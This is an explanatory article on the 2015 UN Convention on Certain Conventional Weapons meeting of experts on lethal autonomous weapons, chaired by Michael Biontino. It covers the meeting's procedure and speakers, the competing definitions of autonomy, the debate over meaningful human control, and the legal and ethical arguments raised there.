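# The 2015 UN Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Chaired by Michael Biontino

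## What was the April 2015 meeting, and how did it work?

The 2015 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS) was a diplomatic conference held at the United Nations in Geneva from 13 to 17 April. Participants discussed weapons that would select and attack targets without further human intervention, which campaigners call killer robots. About ninety states sent delegations, thirty invited specialists gave talks, and the German ambassador Michael Biontino chaired the meeting. Participants had no power to negotiate a treaty or make decisions, and the meeting's only product was a report that Biontino wrote in his own name.

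States had not agreed on a definition of LAWS. The closing press release, UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015), gave a general understanding of them as weapons that could identify and attack a target without human supervision. On the first morning, Meier (2015), the head of the American delegation, told delegates in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* that they had come to discuss future weapons, which excluded remotely piloted drones and everything else already in service.

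### The treaty and its procedure

The meeting took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that entered into force in 1983. Conventional weapons are those that are not nuclear, chemical or biological. According to its full title, the treaty covers those that may be "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects". The convention itself contains general rules, such as how states join, while separate protocols contain the bans and restrictions. There were five protocols in 2015, and the parties can negotiate more.

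Protocol IV, adopted in 1995, is the most relevant precedent for LAWS because it banned blinding lasers before any army had fielded them. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite it to show that CCW states can outlaw a weapon in advance.

The CCW is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Three IHL rules came up all week. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military targets from civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military advantage. Precautions in attack requires commanders to take steps to spare civilians. Delegates also talked a great deal about Article 36 reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions requires each state party to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before using it. A British campaign group called Article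 36, after the provision, also attended the meeting.

CCW states decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single government objects. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council are parties, and any one of them could have blocked any discussion of the subject. The consensus rule largely explains why the 2015 meeting was a week of non-binding talks, which is about the easiest thing to ask a reluctant government to accept.

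The more serious format is a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which, despite its name, is a working body open to all states. CCW states had used such groups for two decades to address landmines, explosive remnants of war and cluster munitions, according to *Report on Activities* (2015) by Mary Wareham, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban on LAWS. A GGE has a formal agenda and rules of procedure, and its members can draft text. For example, the United Nations agenda for the later GGE on LAWS includes formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus.

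At an informal meeting of experts, outside specialists open each session, delegations ask questions or read out their views, and the chair writes up the discussion. Delegations do not negotiate a text. When states renewed the arrangement for 2016, they let participants agree on recommendations by consensus, according to the mandate published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The 2015 meeting did not have that power. States outside the treaty could attend and speak, as they could have in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

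### The route to April 2015

Governments first discussed lethal autonomous weapons together at the Human Rights Council in May 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, presented a report calling for a moratorium on them. Twenty states responded. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014) lists Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States among those that wanted the CCW to take up the matter. Pakistan would soon demand a ban and the United States would resist discussing outcomes, but both could accept the CCW as the venue. On 15 November 2013 the CCW parties agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting.

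The French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel chaired that first meeting, from 13 to 16 May 2014. It had sessions on technical, ethical, legal and operational questions, and all 18 invited speakers were men. Two roboticists who had been arguing for years, Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey, held a formal debate. Arkin thought well-designed machines could spare civilians better than human soldiers do, and Sharkey argued against him. Biontino chaired the technical sessions, so he already knew the subject and many of the delegates when he chaired the 2015 meeting.

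In November 2014 the parties agreed to hold a second, longer round of up to five days. The mandate, which UNODA reproduces, was to discuss questions about "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", within the purposes of the convention. Biontino, as chair, had to report to the annual CCW meeting in November 2015 "under his or her own responsibility", so the delegations did not all have to approve the wording. The report also had to be one "objectively reflecting the discussions held", which kept him from using it to advance a plan of his own.

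### How Biontino prepared

Remigiusz Henczel of Poland, who had presided over the November 2014 meeting, consulted governments and appointed Biontino in December. Biontino was then Germany's permanent representative to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing arms control forum in Geneva. He consulted states and others over the following months, and wrote to the Campaign on 6 January 2015.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) replied on 14 January with a long list of requests. It wanted every session to address "meaningful human control", meaning the role humans should keep in individual attacks. It also asked for time to discuss international peace and security, more women among the speakers, and more experts from outside Europe and North America. The letter proposed 17 people, five of whom were included in the programme: Maya Brehm, Bonnie Docherty, Christof Heyns, Sarah Knuckey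 and Heather Roff. Security had its own session. Human control was a main topic of the Tuesday afternoon session but did not become a standing item. It is hard to tell how much the letter influenced Biontino, since Austria and India had also pressed for discussion of international security.

A few weeks before the meeting, Biontino circulated an annotated programme of work and a "food-for-thought" paper in the official UN languages. The paper set out questions for delegations to answer under each heading, including whether there should be "a transparency mechanism to monitor the acquisition" of LAWS. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *2015 CCW meeting on killer robots* (2015), the programme included a question for Friday's discussion about where states saw common ground on elements for a ban, restrictions, regulations or a code of conduct.

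Biontino had also invited governments to send their views in writing. Five did, none of them permanent members of the Security Council. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers and other documents submitted to the 2015 CCW Meeting* lists what they sent. Austria wrote about meaningful human control, and Chile wrote about human rights and ethics. Cuba sent a national position paper in Spanish, Japan sent a statement of its views, and Pakistan sent a paper with a covering letter from its ambassador, Zamir Akram.

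All this fitted the aim Biontino later described in his summary for UN Geneva, which was to build on the 2014 discussion and, "where appropriate", to have "a more policy-oriented discussion". He could propose that but had no means of enforcing it. Meier thanked him for the food-for-thought paper but said in the same speech that it was "premature" to try to determine where the discussions should lead.

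### The programme and the speakers

Ambassador Ravinath Aryasinha of Sri Lanka, who was to preside over the November 2015 meeting, opened the proceedings on Monday morning. Thirty-two states spoke in the general debate that followed. The meeting then held eight sessions of up to three hours each. Biontino had asked another ambassador to preside over each session as a "friend of the chair". The table combines the official timetable in UNODA's *Réunion d'experts de 2015 sur les systèmes d'armes létales autonomes* with the affiliations in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts*.

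| Session | Subject | Friend of the chair | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monday afternoon | Technical issues | Yvette Stevens, Sierra Leone | Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley); Andrea Omicini (University of Bologna); Paul Scharre (Center for a New American Security) |
| 2. Tuesday morning | Technical issues, continued | Urs Schmid, Switzerland | Elizabeth Quintana (Royal United Services Institute); Heather Roff (University of Denver); Wolfgang Richter (German Institute for International and Security Affairs); Frédéric Vanderhaegen (University of Valenciennes); Darren Ansell (University of Central Lancashire) |
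| 3. Tuesday afternoon | Characteristics of LAWS | Päivi Kairamo, Finland | Maya Brehm (Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights); Marcel Dickow (German Institute for International and Security Affairs); Neil Davison (International Committee of the Red Cross); Nehal Bhuta (European University Institute) |
| 4. Wednesday morning | Characteristics, continued: technology with both civilian and military uses | Ahn Youngjip, South Korea | Pekka Appelqvist (Finnish Ministry of Defence); Giovanni Sartor (European University Institute); Jason Millar (Carleton University); Sibylle Bauer (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute); Caitríona McLeish (Harvard Sussex Program) |
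| 5. Wednesday afternoon | Challenges to IHL | Zsuzsanna Horváth, Hungary | Kathleen Lawand (International Committee of the Red Cross); Eric Talbot Jensen (Brigham Young University); William Boothby (Geneva Centre for Security Policy) |
| 6. Thursday morning | Overarching issues: human rights and ethics | Marta Maurás, Chile | Christof Heyns (UN special rapporteur); Bonnie Docherty (Human Rights Watch); Karolina Zawieska (Industrial Research Institute for Automation and Measurements); Patrick Lin (California Polytechnic State University) |
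| 7. Thursday afternoon | Overarching issues: general security | Ravinath Aryasinha, Sri Lanka | Monika Chansoria (Centre for Land Warfare Studies, Delhi); Michael Horowitz (University of Pennsylvania); Jean-Marc Rickli (King's College London) |
| 8. Friday morning | Transparency and the way ahead | Filloreta Kodra, Albania | Sarah Knuckey (Columbia Law School); Jeroen van den Hoven (Delft University of Technology); Ian Anthony (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute) |

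Ten of the thirty speakers were women, and only the opening panel was all male. The speakers' geographical spread had changed much less. Chansoria worked in Delhi and Heyns at the University of Pretoria, while everyone else had an affiliation in Europe or North America. Nobody came from a Russian or Chinese institution. On the last day, China's delegation asked for an equitable geographical spread among future chairs, coordinators and experts.

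Some of the experts also had a stake in the debate. Brehm, Docherty and Roff belonged to member organisations of the Campaign, though they spoke in a personal capacity. The Campaign's preview introduced Brehm as a member of the group Article 36, but the list of statements gives her affiliation as the Geneva Academy. Davison and Lawand worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had its own positions to put forward.

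Delegations spoke more as the week went on. On Monday afternoon they mostly put short questions to the panel. By Tuesday afternoon many were giving detailed statements of their positions, and 16 states took the floor in the session on IHL. On Friday, after the transparency panel, Biontino himself chaired the discussion of next steps, which ran past lunch. During the week's lunch breaks, the Campaign held three briefings, the UN's disarmament research institute held one on transparency, and UNODA and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy held one on legal reviews of weapons.

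### Attendance and the record

Sources differ slightly on how many states attended. Wareham gives 90, made up of 76 parties to the CCW, one state that had signed but not ratified it, and 13 that had done neither. Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, a report for the magazine *Arms Control Today*, gives 88. Neither explains how the states were counted, and the difference is probably not meaningful. For the 2014 meeting, Wareham gives 87 states in the overview of a report and 86 in its body, and mentions two dozen more that registered but did not attend. On either count, turnout in 2015 was about the same as the year before.

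The convention had 120 parties that April, and by Wareham's figures more than a third of them did not attend. China remarked on Friday that few developing countries were present, which made it hard to know what the majority thought. Still, seven states spoke about autonomous weapons in an international forum for the first time: Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Denmark, Poland, Sri Lanka and Zambia.

The meeting was not webcast. Wareham's report is the fullest public record of who said what, but she was a party to the debate. She worked from campaigners' notes and from statements that the CCW's support unit at the UN and the Reaching Critical Will project had posted online. One of the note-takers, Docherty, was also one of the thirty experts.

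Readers can check her account against several sources. UNODA's page has the timetable and the texts of most statements and presentations. Reaching Critical Will, a project of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, has a similar collection. The League is a member of the Campaign, but the texts are the delegations' own. Morley's article is short but independent of the Campaign.

Wareham's account of the week matches the UN timetable on all eight sessions and all thirty names, but her tallies are less accurate. She says 18 states raised meaningful human control in the opening debate but names 19, including Greece, which did not speak that morning. Her list of 28 states in the closing exchange omits Mongolia, which Reaching Critical Will includes among Friday's speakers.

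Wareham's descriptions of what governments wanted need to be read more carefully than her lists. For example, she writes that only the United States and Israel explicitly left open the possibility of acquiring fully autonomous weapons. Meier had told the meeting that American policy "neither encourages nor prohibits the development of such future systems". Wareham's reading of the American position is fair, but she writes as a campaigner, and Meier's own words were more guarded.

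## What did the experts say about the technology and about human control?

Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading textbook on artificial intelligence, spoke on Monday's technical panel and urged governments to act soon because the field was advancing so quickly. Mark Gubrud, who described the talk for The New Atlantis (2015), was not a neutral observer. He had just read out the opening statement of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars that favours a ban. By his account, Russell told delegates that computers had matched humans at recognising faces and a thousand categories of objects, had overtaken them at controlling aircraft, and could do this in milliseconds with fast cameras. Russell disliked the standard picture of a killer robot as a gleaming metal humanoid, because engineers would soon be able to build something much faster and more accurate.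 He said a small drone could not carry much firepower, but a gram of shaped explosive would pierce a skull. He expected physics, rather than AI, to limit what these weapons could do.

Welsh (2015) reported in *Battle lines drawn around the legality of 'killer robots'* that Russell put face and gait recognition at "superhuman" levels but stressed that robots could not yet tell combatants from civilians, a distinction international humanitarian law (IHL) requires. Russell thought compliance with IHL was the wrong question and that governments should ask where an arms race would end. Russell (2022) later called the early focus on accidental targeting "a strategic mistake".

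Russell also told the diplomats that defining autonomy was "straight-forward" and should not hold up an agreement. According to Wareham, he thought it should be possible to tell from a weapon's software or hardware whether it allowed meaningful human control. An engineer may be able to find out this way whether a weapon will fire without an order, but only governments could decide how much human control was enough, and they did not agree on that.

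Paul Scharre's talk was more useful on definitions, because he showed that people were using one word for several different things. He had helped design American policy on autonomous weapons at the Pentagon before joining the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS published the text of his talk as *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015).

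Scharre began with the relationship between the person and the machine. A semi-autonomous system stops and waits for a human to approve the next step. A supervised system carries on unless a human intervenes, and with a fully autonomous system nobody can intervene. Specialists describe these as having a human in, on or out of the loop. The machine's intelligence is a separate matter, and there is no agreed point at which a complex automatic machine becomes autonomous. Scharre thought the task mattered most, since a toaster and a landmine are both very simple automatic devices but do very different things.

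The relevant task for LAWS is choosing which specific target to attack. Armed forces had used homing missiles and torpedoes for over 70 years and often could not control them after launch, but a person, rather than the machine, had chosen the target. An autonomous weapon would not have to be clever to make that choice. Scharre compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue, which played by itself without being self-aware. On Wednesday China's delegation asked what the inherent feature of LAWS was, if not intelligence. One answer, from Scharre's talk, is that they select and engage targets on their own.

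Scharre thought armies might want autonomous weapons for their speed. At least 30 countries already had supervised defensive systems that could fire on their own at rockets and missiles arriving too fast for human operators to respond. Jamming was another reason, since an operator cannot approve an attack by a drone that has lost its radio link. But he pointed out that a person could approve targets over a connection as slow as a 1990s dial-up modem. Some countries might also build autonomous weapons simply because they feared that others would.

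### Software failures and military uses

On Tuesday morning Darren Ansell explained how faulty software could kill people by mistake. Designers may get the requirements wrong or leave some out. Programmers may make errors that testers then miss, soldiers may use the weapon in ways nobody expected, and hackers may break in. Engineers face these problems with any complex software, but with an autonomous weapon there may be nobody able to stop it before it fires.

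Frédéric Vanderhaegen argued that autonomous weapons could become unstable through dissonance, meaning a conflict between things that ought to agree. He said such a conflict could affect what a system knows, whether it is available, or what it is supposed to do. Ireland's delegation asked whether a weapon that learns might have unintended consequences, and whether the learning itself was dangerous. The US delegation described the Pentagon's 2012 directive as a set of minimum safeguards and said developers had to test these systems until the systems behaved as intended.

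One of Scharre's worries was that autonomous weapons could cause harm even when they worked as designed, which testing would not prevent. On 6 May 2010 an automated stock trade interacted with high-frequency trading algorithms, and the American stock market lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. Rival autonomous weapons could interact just as badly, and armies are unlikely to show each other their algorithms. Scharre wanted governments to discuss "rules of the road" to prevent this. Gubrud asked whether such talks would do as much to legalise killer robots as to make them safe.

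Elizabeth Quintana, Heather Roff and Wolfgang Richter discussed the military case for the weapons. Between them, they listed as benefits wider capabilities across theatres of war, savings on personnel and other costs, and better awareness of the battlefield. They listed more dangers than benefits. The weapons might not work with other forces' equipment, might fail to distinguish civilians from fighters, and might cause disproportionate damage. They could also make governments readier to intervene abroad, and could spread to armed groups or to police forces that abuse human rights.

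American delegates stressed the benefits of LAWS, which they said could be a "force multiplier" and reduce the risk to soldiers. India's delegate said LAWS would overturn the view of the Prussian theorist Clausewitz that war is a means to a political end, and asked how a state fighting with autonomous weapons would know when it had achieved its aim and should stop.

The experts were describing the technology of 2015. Both armies in the war in Ukraine have since fielded attack drones that can lock on to a target chosen by the operator and steer themselves to it if jamming cuts the radio link. These drones are semi-autonomous by Scharre's definitions because a person still picks the target, but jamming was one of the pressures he described in Geneva.

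Wednesday morning's session covered technology with both civilian and military uses, including lessons from the bans on biological and chemical weapons, the field of Caitríona McLeish's research programme. Medical researchers need dangerous microbes and industry needs toxic chemicals, so those treaties largely ban hostile purposes and leave peaceful work alone. A treaty on LAWS could likewise prohibit weapons that choose their own targets and leave image recognition and navigation software unrestricted. This fits Russell's view that a ban would not hold back beneficial AI. But software is much easier to copy and hide than a chemical stockpile, so checking compliance would be harder. China thought it was too early even to say whether LAWS would be conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction.

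### What counts as autonomous?

Neil Davison spoke on Tuesday afternoon for the ICRC, which wanted delegates to concentrate on what it called critical functions. The ICRC's opening statement, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking targets, while attacking includes intercepting, damaging and destroying them. The ICRC chose these functions because they are the most relevant to the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

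The ICRC's definition deliberately covered some weapons already in service. Most of these operated autonomously only for short periods, on narrow tasks, with a person watching. The ICRC thought governments could learn from those limits, and worried that they would neglect existing weapons if they talked only about the distant future. Meier, by contrast, had excluded existing weapons from the discussion.

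France preferred to distinguish automated from autonomous systems by their predictability. Boulanin (2016) explains in *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW* that the French called a system automated if it worked in a structured and predictable environment. An autonomous system could operate in open and changing conditions, so its operator could not always foresee what it would do. The test therefore depends on the setting as well as the machine, since the same weapon might be predictable at sea and unpredictable in a city.

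The United Kingdom had a much stricter definition of autonomy. British military doctrine from 2011 required an autonomous system to have "the same level of situation understanding as a human". A machine that followed a set of rules without that understanding was only automated. The British did not present this definition at the meeting, but it explains their claim that LAWS "do not exist and may never exist". On Tuesday they listed ten questions that targeting staff ask before an attack, and said that a robot able to answer them was beyond even the technology envisaged for the future.

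The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) reported that the UK also saw no "utility" in a fully autonomous weapon. The British definition made such a weapon easy to give up. Welsh thought that Taranis, a stealth drone that the British company BAE Systems was developing, was a likely candidate for some form of lethal autonomy. Under the British definition, the UK could still have called Taranis automated rather than autonomous if it chose targets by following rules.

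Marcel Dickow, who spoke on the same panel as Davison, published another approach with four colleagues that December. In *First Steps towards a Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) in Weapons Systems* (Dickow, Dahlmann and colleagues, 2015), they scored weapons on fourteen characteristics, including range, speed, kill radius, sensors and encryption, generally from 1 to 10. The lack of human control, the ability to navigate and the ability to carry out abstract orders counted double, so the maximum score was 170. They suggested a closer look at any weapon that scored at least half of that, and admitted that the threshold was arbitrary.

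#### The example of Phalanx

Phalanx is a good test of these approaches. It is a 20 mm gun, developed in the 1970s, that defends ships against missiles and other incoming fire at very short range. It has one radar for surveillance and another for tracking. Once the crew has switched it to automatic mode, it classifies objects by features such as speed and course and fires on its own, but it cannot tell friend from foe.

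| Approach | What makes a weapon autonomous or too risky | Does Phalanx count? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | It selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Yes, in automatic mode |
| Scharre | It decides which specific targets to attack | Yes, as a limited, supervised autonomous weapon |
| France | It acts unpredictably in open, changing conditions | No, because it does a fixed task in a fairly predictable setting |
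| United Kingdom | It understands a situation as well as a human | No, it is only automated |
| Dickow and colleagues | It scores at least 50% for autonomy and military capability combined | No, it scores 35.9% |

Phalanx scores low under Dickow's method, even though Dickow and colleagues gave it 9 out of 10 for lack of human control. Its fourteen scores add up to 48, and counting the three important ones twice brings the total to 61 out of 170, or 36%. The total is low because Phalanx cannot move around, has a short range and carries out simple orders. The Eurofighter, a jet with a pilot on board, gets 48.8%. Dickow and colleagues included it as an artificial test case, but its score shows that the method measures military power as much as autonomy.

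The only weapons above 50% were a future carrier-based drone and a hypothetical robot insect, alone or in a swarm. Dickow and colleagues thought this made the threshold plausible, because people commonly agreed that LAWS did not yet exist. This reasoning is close to circular, because whether LAWS exist depends on how they are defined. Dickow and colleagues also scored Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1990s that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. Harpy finds its own target and got 9 out of 10 for lack of human control, but its total was 47.1%.

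The American position was awkward too. Under the Pentagon's 2012 directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself, even under human supervision. Phalanx seems to meet that definition, but Meier had excluded existing weapons from the discussion. One delegate could therefore say that no country had LAWS and another that thirty countries had a limited form of them, and both would be factually correct.

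### The dispute over meaningful human control

Many delegations preferred to start from the human role. In the opening debate, Wareham counted 18 states that expressed interest in meaningful human control. Not all of them wanted a ban. The Czech Republic, for example, said that a decision to kill must remain under meaningful human control, but was cautious about prohibition. Poland called the concept a useful framework that did not commit anyone to a particular outcome.

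Maya Brehm presented the idea on Tuesday afternoon and distinguished between the aspects of an attack that a person might control. *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) cites her talk and lists five: why someone or something becomes a target, how the attacker uses force, who or what suffers harm, when, and where. A commander may control only some of these. For example, when a crew switches on Phalanx, it largely settles where and when the gun may fire, but does not pick out each incoming object.

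The campaign group Article 36, which had coined the phrase "meaningful human control", wanted human control over every individual attack. In its speeches, collected in *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015), the group explained that a commander needs enough information about the place and time of an attack to judge its military value and the danger to civilians. Control weakens if the weapon operates for longer, over a wider area, or among more people and objects that resemble its targets. It also weakens if the weapon identifies targets by broader "proxy indicators", signs that stand in for the target itself.

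Several governments were unconvinced by the concept of meaningful human control. France called it "too vague" and suggested talking about autonomy and predictability instead. India said its doubts had deepened since 2014 because the term's meaning and purpose were still unclear. Pakistan was "equally confused". China warned against assuming that states which had not spoken were in favour. Switzerland, which Wareham lists among the interested states, said words such as meaningful, effective, adequate and appropriate had "no meaning by themselves" and needed a clearly identified goal.

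Israel made perhaps the most damaging objection, that even supporters of "meaningful human control" disagreed about what it meant. Welsh quotes its delegation as saying that some wanted a human to control or oversee each targeting action in real time, while others thought a human setting limits in advance could be enough. Israel argued that LAWS would not really make decisions, because they would operate as humans had programmed them. Welsh says the UK also thought that programming might one day count as acceptable control. If programming is enough, it is hard to think of a weapon that would not count as under human control.

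Even with more detailed definitions, groups that wanted meaningful human control could disagree about which weapons allowed it. In 2014 ICRAC had said that the operator must take an active part in the attack and have time to deliberate about the target. A crew using the Phalanx gun against a fast missile has no such time. Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015), in *CNAS Primer on LAWS for UN Delegates*, asked for informed decisions about using the weapon, enough information to ensure that its use was lawful, and proper testing and training. A well-trained Phalanx crew could probably meet those conditions by deciding when to turn the gun on.

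The United States proposed "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the wording of its 2012 directive. On Wednesday its delegates said that "meaningful human control" could be ambiguous, or that people could read it too narrowly and overlook much of the human activity involved. They wanted human judgment throughout a weapon's development, acquisition and use. This has some merit, since careful design and testing affect what happens in an attack. But "appropriate" is no clearer than "meaningful", as the Swiss had pointed out, and a designer working years earlier cannot take account of a civilian who has just walked into view.

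Putting a person in charge would not guarantee good decisions either. Jason Millar told Wednesday's session that morally irrelevant details of a situation can seriously impair human judgment, so the design of the operator's controls matters. Pakistan asked whether it made sense for humans to keep making decisions based on information from a machine.

Supporters of meaningful human control had a reasonable reply to critics who called the term vague. Article 36 pointed out that no state had argued for weapons without human control, or with control "devoid of meaning", and invited the critics to help define the term in future meetings. Article 36 (2016) later wrote that "meaningful" mainly served to show that governments still had to work out what kind of control was necessary. Crootof saw an advantage in the imprecision, because states often find it easier to agree on a broad principle and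 settle the details later.

Article 36 was less convincing when it suggested that a government's opinion of the concept probably depended on whether it wanted to develop fully autonomous weapons. France said it had no plans for weapons that fire autonomously, and Pakistan wanted a ban.

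## Did the speakers think such weapons could be lawful, ethical and safe for international security?

According to Wareham, two of the three lawyers who spoke on Wednesday afternoon, William Boothby and Eric Talbot Jensen, argued that existing international humanitarian law was sufficient to deal with autonomous weapons, and they rejected both a ban and a moratorium. The third, Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC, thought governments still had too much to settle together, and many of the states that spoke afterwards also had doubts.

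### What an attacker has to do

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives such as an arms depot. A soldier who surrenders, or is too badly wounded to fight, is no longer a lawful target. A machine would therefore have to recognise surrender, serious injury and direct participation in the fighting, as well as uniforms and rifles.

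Proportionality requires the attacker to weigh the civilian harm expected from an attack against its "concrete and direct" military advantage. The two have no common unit, and the value of destroying a bridge can change within an hour as the battle moves. Better sensors would not solve this problem. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack if they learn that it would be unlawful. If a weapon is out of contact, only the weapon itself could call off the attack, and it would have to be able to judge whether the attack was unlawful.

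Germany did not think machines would be technically able to follow these rules. Norway found it hard to imagine that they could, and Pakistan was convinced that LAWS would break them. Sweden thought it might be too early to say in general whether weapons that had no agreed definition and might not exist were lawful. France also wanted to wait, since much would depend on where the weapon was used. That seems right, because a weapon that hunts submarines in the open ocean will meet far fewer civilians than one that hunts gunmen in a city.

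Israel took the most favorable view of the weapons, saying in the opening debate that their "prudent employment" might even promote compliance with IHL. Ronald Arkin had made a similar case in 2014, arguing that a machine does not panic or take revenge, and can hold its fire because it does not fear for its life. But according to the ICRC's report on an expert meeting it held in 2014, remotely operated weapons could provide many of the same advantages under direct human control. A drone pilot, for example, is not in danger either. To support Israel's claim, autonomous weapons would therefore have to do better than remotely operated ones, which is harder than doing better than a frightened infantryman.

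### Whether national reviews are enough

Boothby and Jensen wanted governments to concentrate on Article 36 reviews of new weapons. The American delegation said that in its own reviews, lawyers ask whether the intended use would cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a type the law already prohibits. Switzerland wanted states to set aside the technical resources to test whether an autonomous weapon behaved predictably and lawfully, and said an army should not field one that failed these tests.

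Lawand said the ICRC encouraged every state to conduct reviews. But she also wanted states to keep discussing their options together, because governments might apply the law inconsistently and a particular weapon might need an outright ban. The campaign group Article 36 said that few states complied with the duty to conduct reviews, and that those which did revealed little about them. Switzerland held that the duty applied to all states, but the United States, Israel, India and Pakistan had not joined the protocol that contains it.

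China asked the two lawyers, Boothby and Jensen, why governments had established the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention if Article 36 already existed. The most plausible answer, which does not help Boothby and Jensen much, is that reviewers can tell a minister that a weapon breaks an existing rule but cannot decide whether states need a new one.

India cited the "creeping nature of technology" and asked at what point an upgrade turns an approved system into a new weapon that the state must review. A missile that needs an operator's approval to attack might require only a software update to attack without it. Without an agreed definition of LAWS, India said, reviewers would not know which changes mattered. It also wondered how a national obligation to review weapons could adequately address a problem that states had brought to an international meeting.

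Brazil asked the speakers whether, if a state built such a weapon, different countries, or even different parts of one army, would set different benchmarks for military advantage and proportionality. Human commanders already disagree about proportionality, but a programmer would have to set the benchmark in advance, and the weapon would then apply it in every attack.

Jensen had also used history to argue against a ban, recalling that governments had abandoned proposals from about a century earlier to outlaw submarines and the use of balloons as weapons platforms. China thought some of the examples were not comparable to autonomous weapons. Steve Goose, who led the arms work of Human Rights Watch, saw no relevance in them in his *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2015). He preferred the example of blinding lasers, which the CCW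 had banned despite strong early opposition. He told delegates that military lawyers had called that ban unnecessary and later made the same objection to bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Goose had the better precedents, but a laser designed to blind people is far easier to define than an autonomous weapon, and armies gave up little by renouncing it.

### Who would be responsible

If an autonomous weapon unlawfully killed civilians, a court might be unable to convict anyone. Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, which a machine does not have, and neither the commander nor the programmer may have foreseen the attack. Critics call this the accountability gap. Belarus illustrated it with the story of a pensioner who put her cat in the microwave, presumably to show that the owner and the manufacturer could each blame the other.

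Norway said robots had no moral judgment and could not be held accountable, so states had to make sure that individuals and governments were held accountable. Israel said the humans who develop and employ the weapon must ensure that it operates within international humanitarian law (IHL). The United Kingdom likewise pointed to its chain of accountability and to command responsibility, the principle that commanders can answer for crimes by their subordinates. France thought accountability needed more work, because IHL depends on criminal law for enforcement. Cuba asked whether the International Criminal Court could establish responsibility.

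Patrick Lin, a philosopher on Thursday's ethics panel, wondered whether governments could close the gap in responsibility by naming a responsible person in advance. Victims could then demand compensation from that person. But Lin acknowledged that this might be unfair to the person named. It would be hard to justify imprisoning an officer for something no reasonable officer could have predicted.

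### Use outside war

Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur, asked delegates on Thursday morning to consider how governments might use autonomous weapons at home. His 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* had already raised concerns about protecting life in both war and peace. Soldiers may generally kill enemy combatants on sight, but under human rights law police officers may kill only as a last resort to protect life. A weapon that was acceptable on a battlefield could therefore be clearly unlawful at a demonstration.

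Heyns also questioned the word "lethal". A machine that chose people to hit with rubber bullets or electric shocks would raise some of the same concerns, but it might fall outside a treaty on lethal weapons. Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), a briefing for the meeting, listed five issues, the first being that the CCW does not cover situations outside armed conflict. A new CCW protocol might therefore leave police forces free to use weapons that armies had given up. Ireland wanted human rights bodies to take up the subject too, and Brazil asked what the Human Rights Council should do.

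The U.S. delegation accepted that human rights law applied. Its statement to the session, *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015), mentions law enforcement, border control and crowd control, and stresses the laws that stop governments from repressing their populations. The delegation also suggested that LAWS might be useful in peacekeeping or in deterring human rights violations. Human Rights Watch (2015) was pleased that the subject had come up, and believed the CCW had never discussed human rights law at such length.

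### Human dignity

Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch based her case on the right to life, the right to a remedy and the principle of dignity. The first two return to questions raised on Wednesday. Governments must not kill people arbitrarily, and victims of a violation are entitled to redress, which is hard to obtain if nobody is responsible. The objection based on dignity is separate because it would apply even if the machine killed only lawful targets and a general accepted full responsibility.

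Lin (2015), in *The right to life and the Martens Clause*, tried to work out what this objection meant. He reported that critics of LAWS associate dignity with accountability, remedy and respect. Naming a responsible party might solve the first two, so he concentrated on respect. Critics believe that a decision to kill a person deserves serious reflection and that computers are incapable of it.

Lin was not sure that real wars met this standard. Few soldiers think about an enemy's moral worth each time they pull the trigger, and some act out of hatred. Nobody expects a bullet, a guided missile or a military dog to reflect. The comparison with the bullet is weak, because a human has chosen where to send it. Lin more convincingly suggested that the weapon's designers and the leaders who authorise its use could reflect on the moral questions beforehand, though he admitted that this would be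 hard to enforce.

Lin then offered two cases from Germany, where dignity comes first in the constitution. In 2006 the courts struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because it treated the passengers as objects and as numbers to weigh against the larger number of people on the ground. In 2004 they had struck down a law allowing broad eavesdropping in suspects' homes. Lin used the cases to show that a serious legal system can put dignity above security. He thought one could argue by analogy that LAWS reduce people to data, since a computer processes only ones and zeros.

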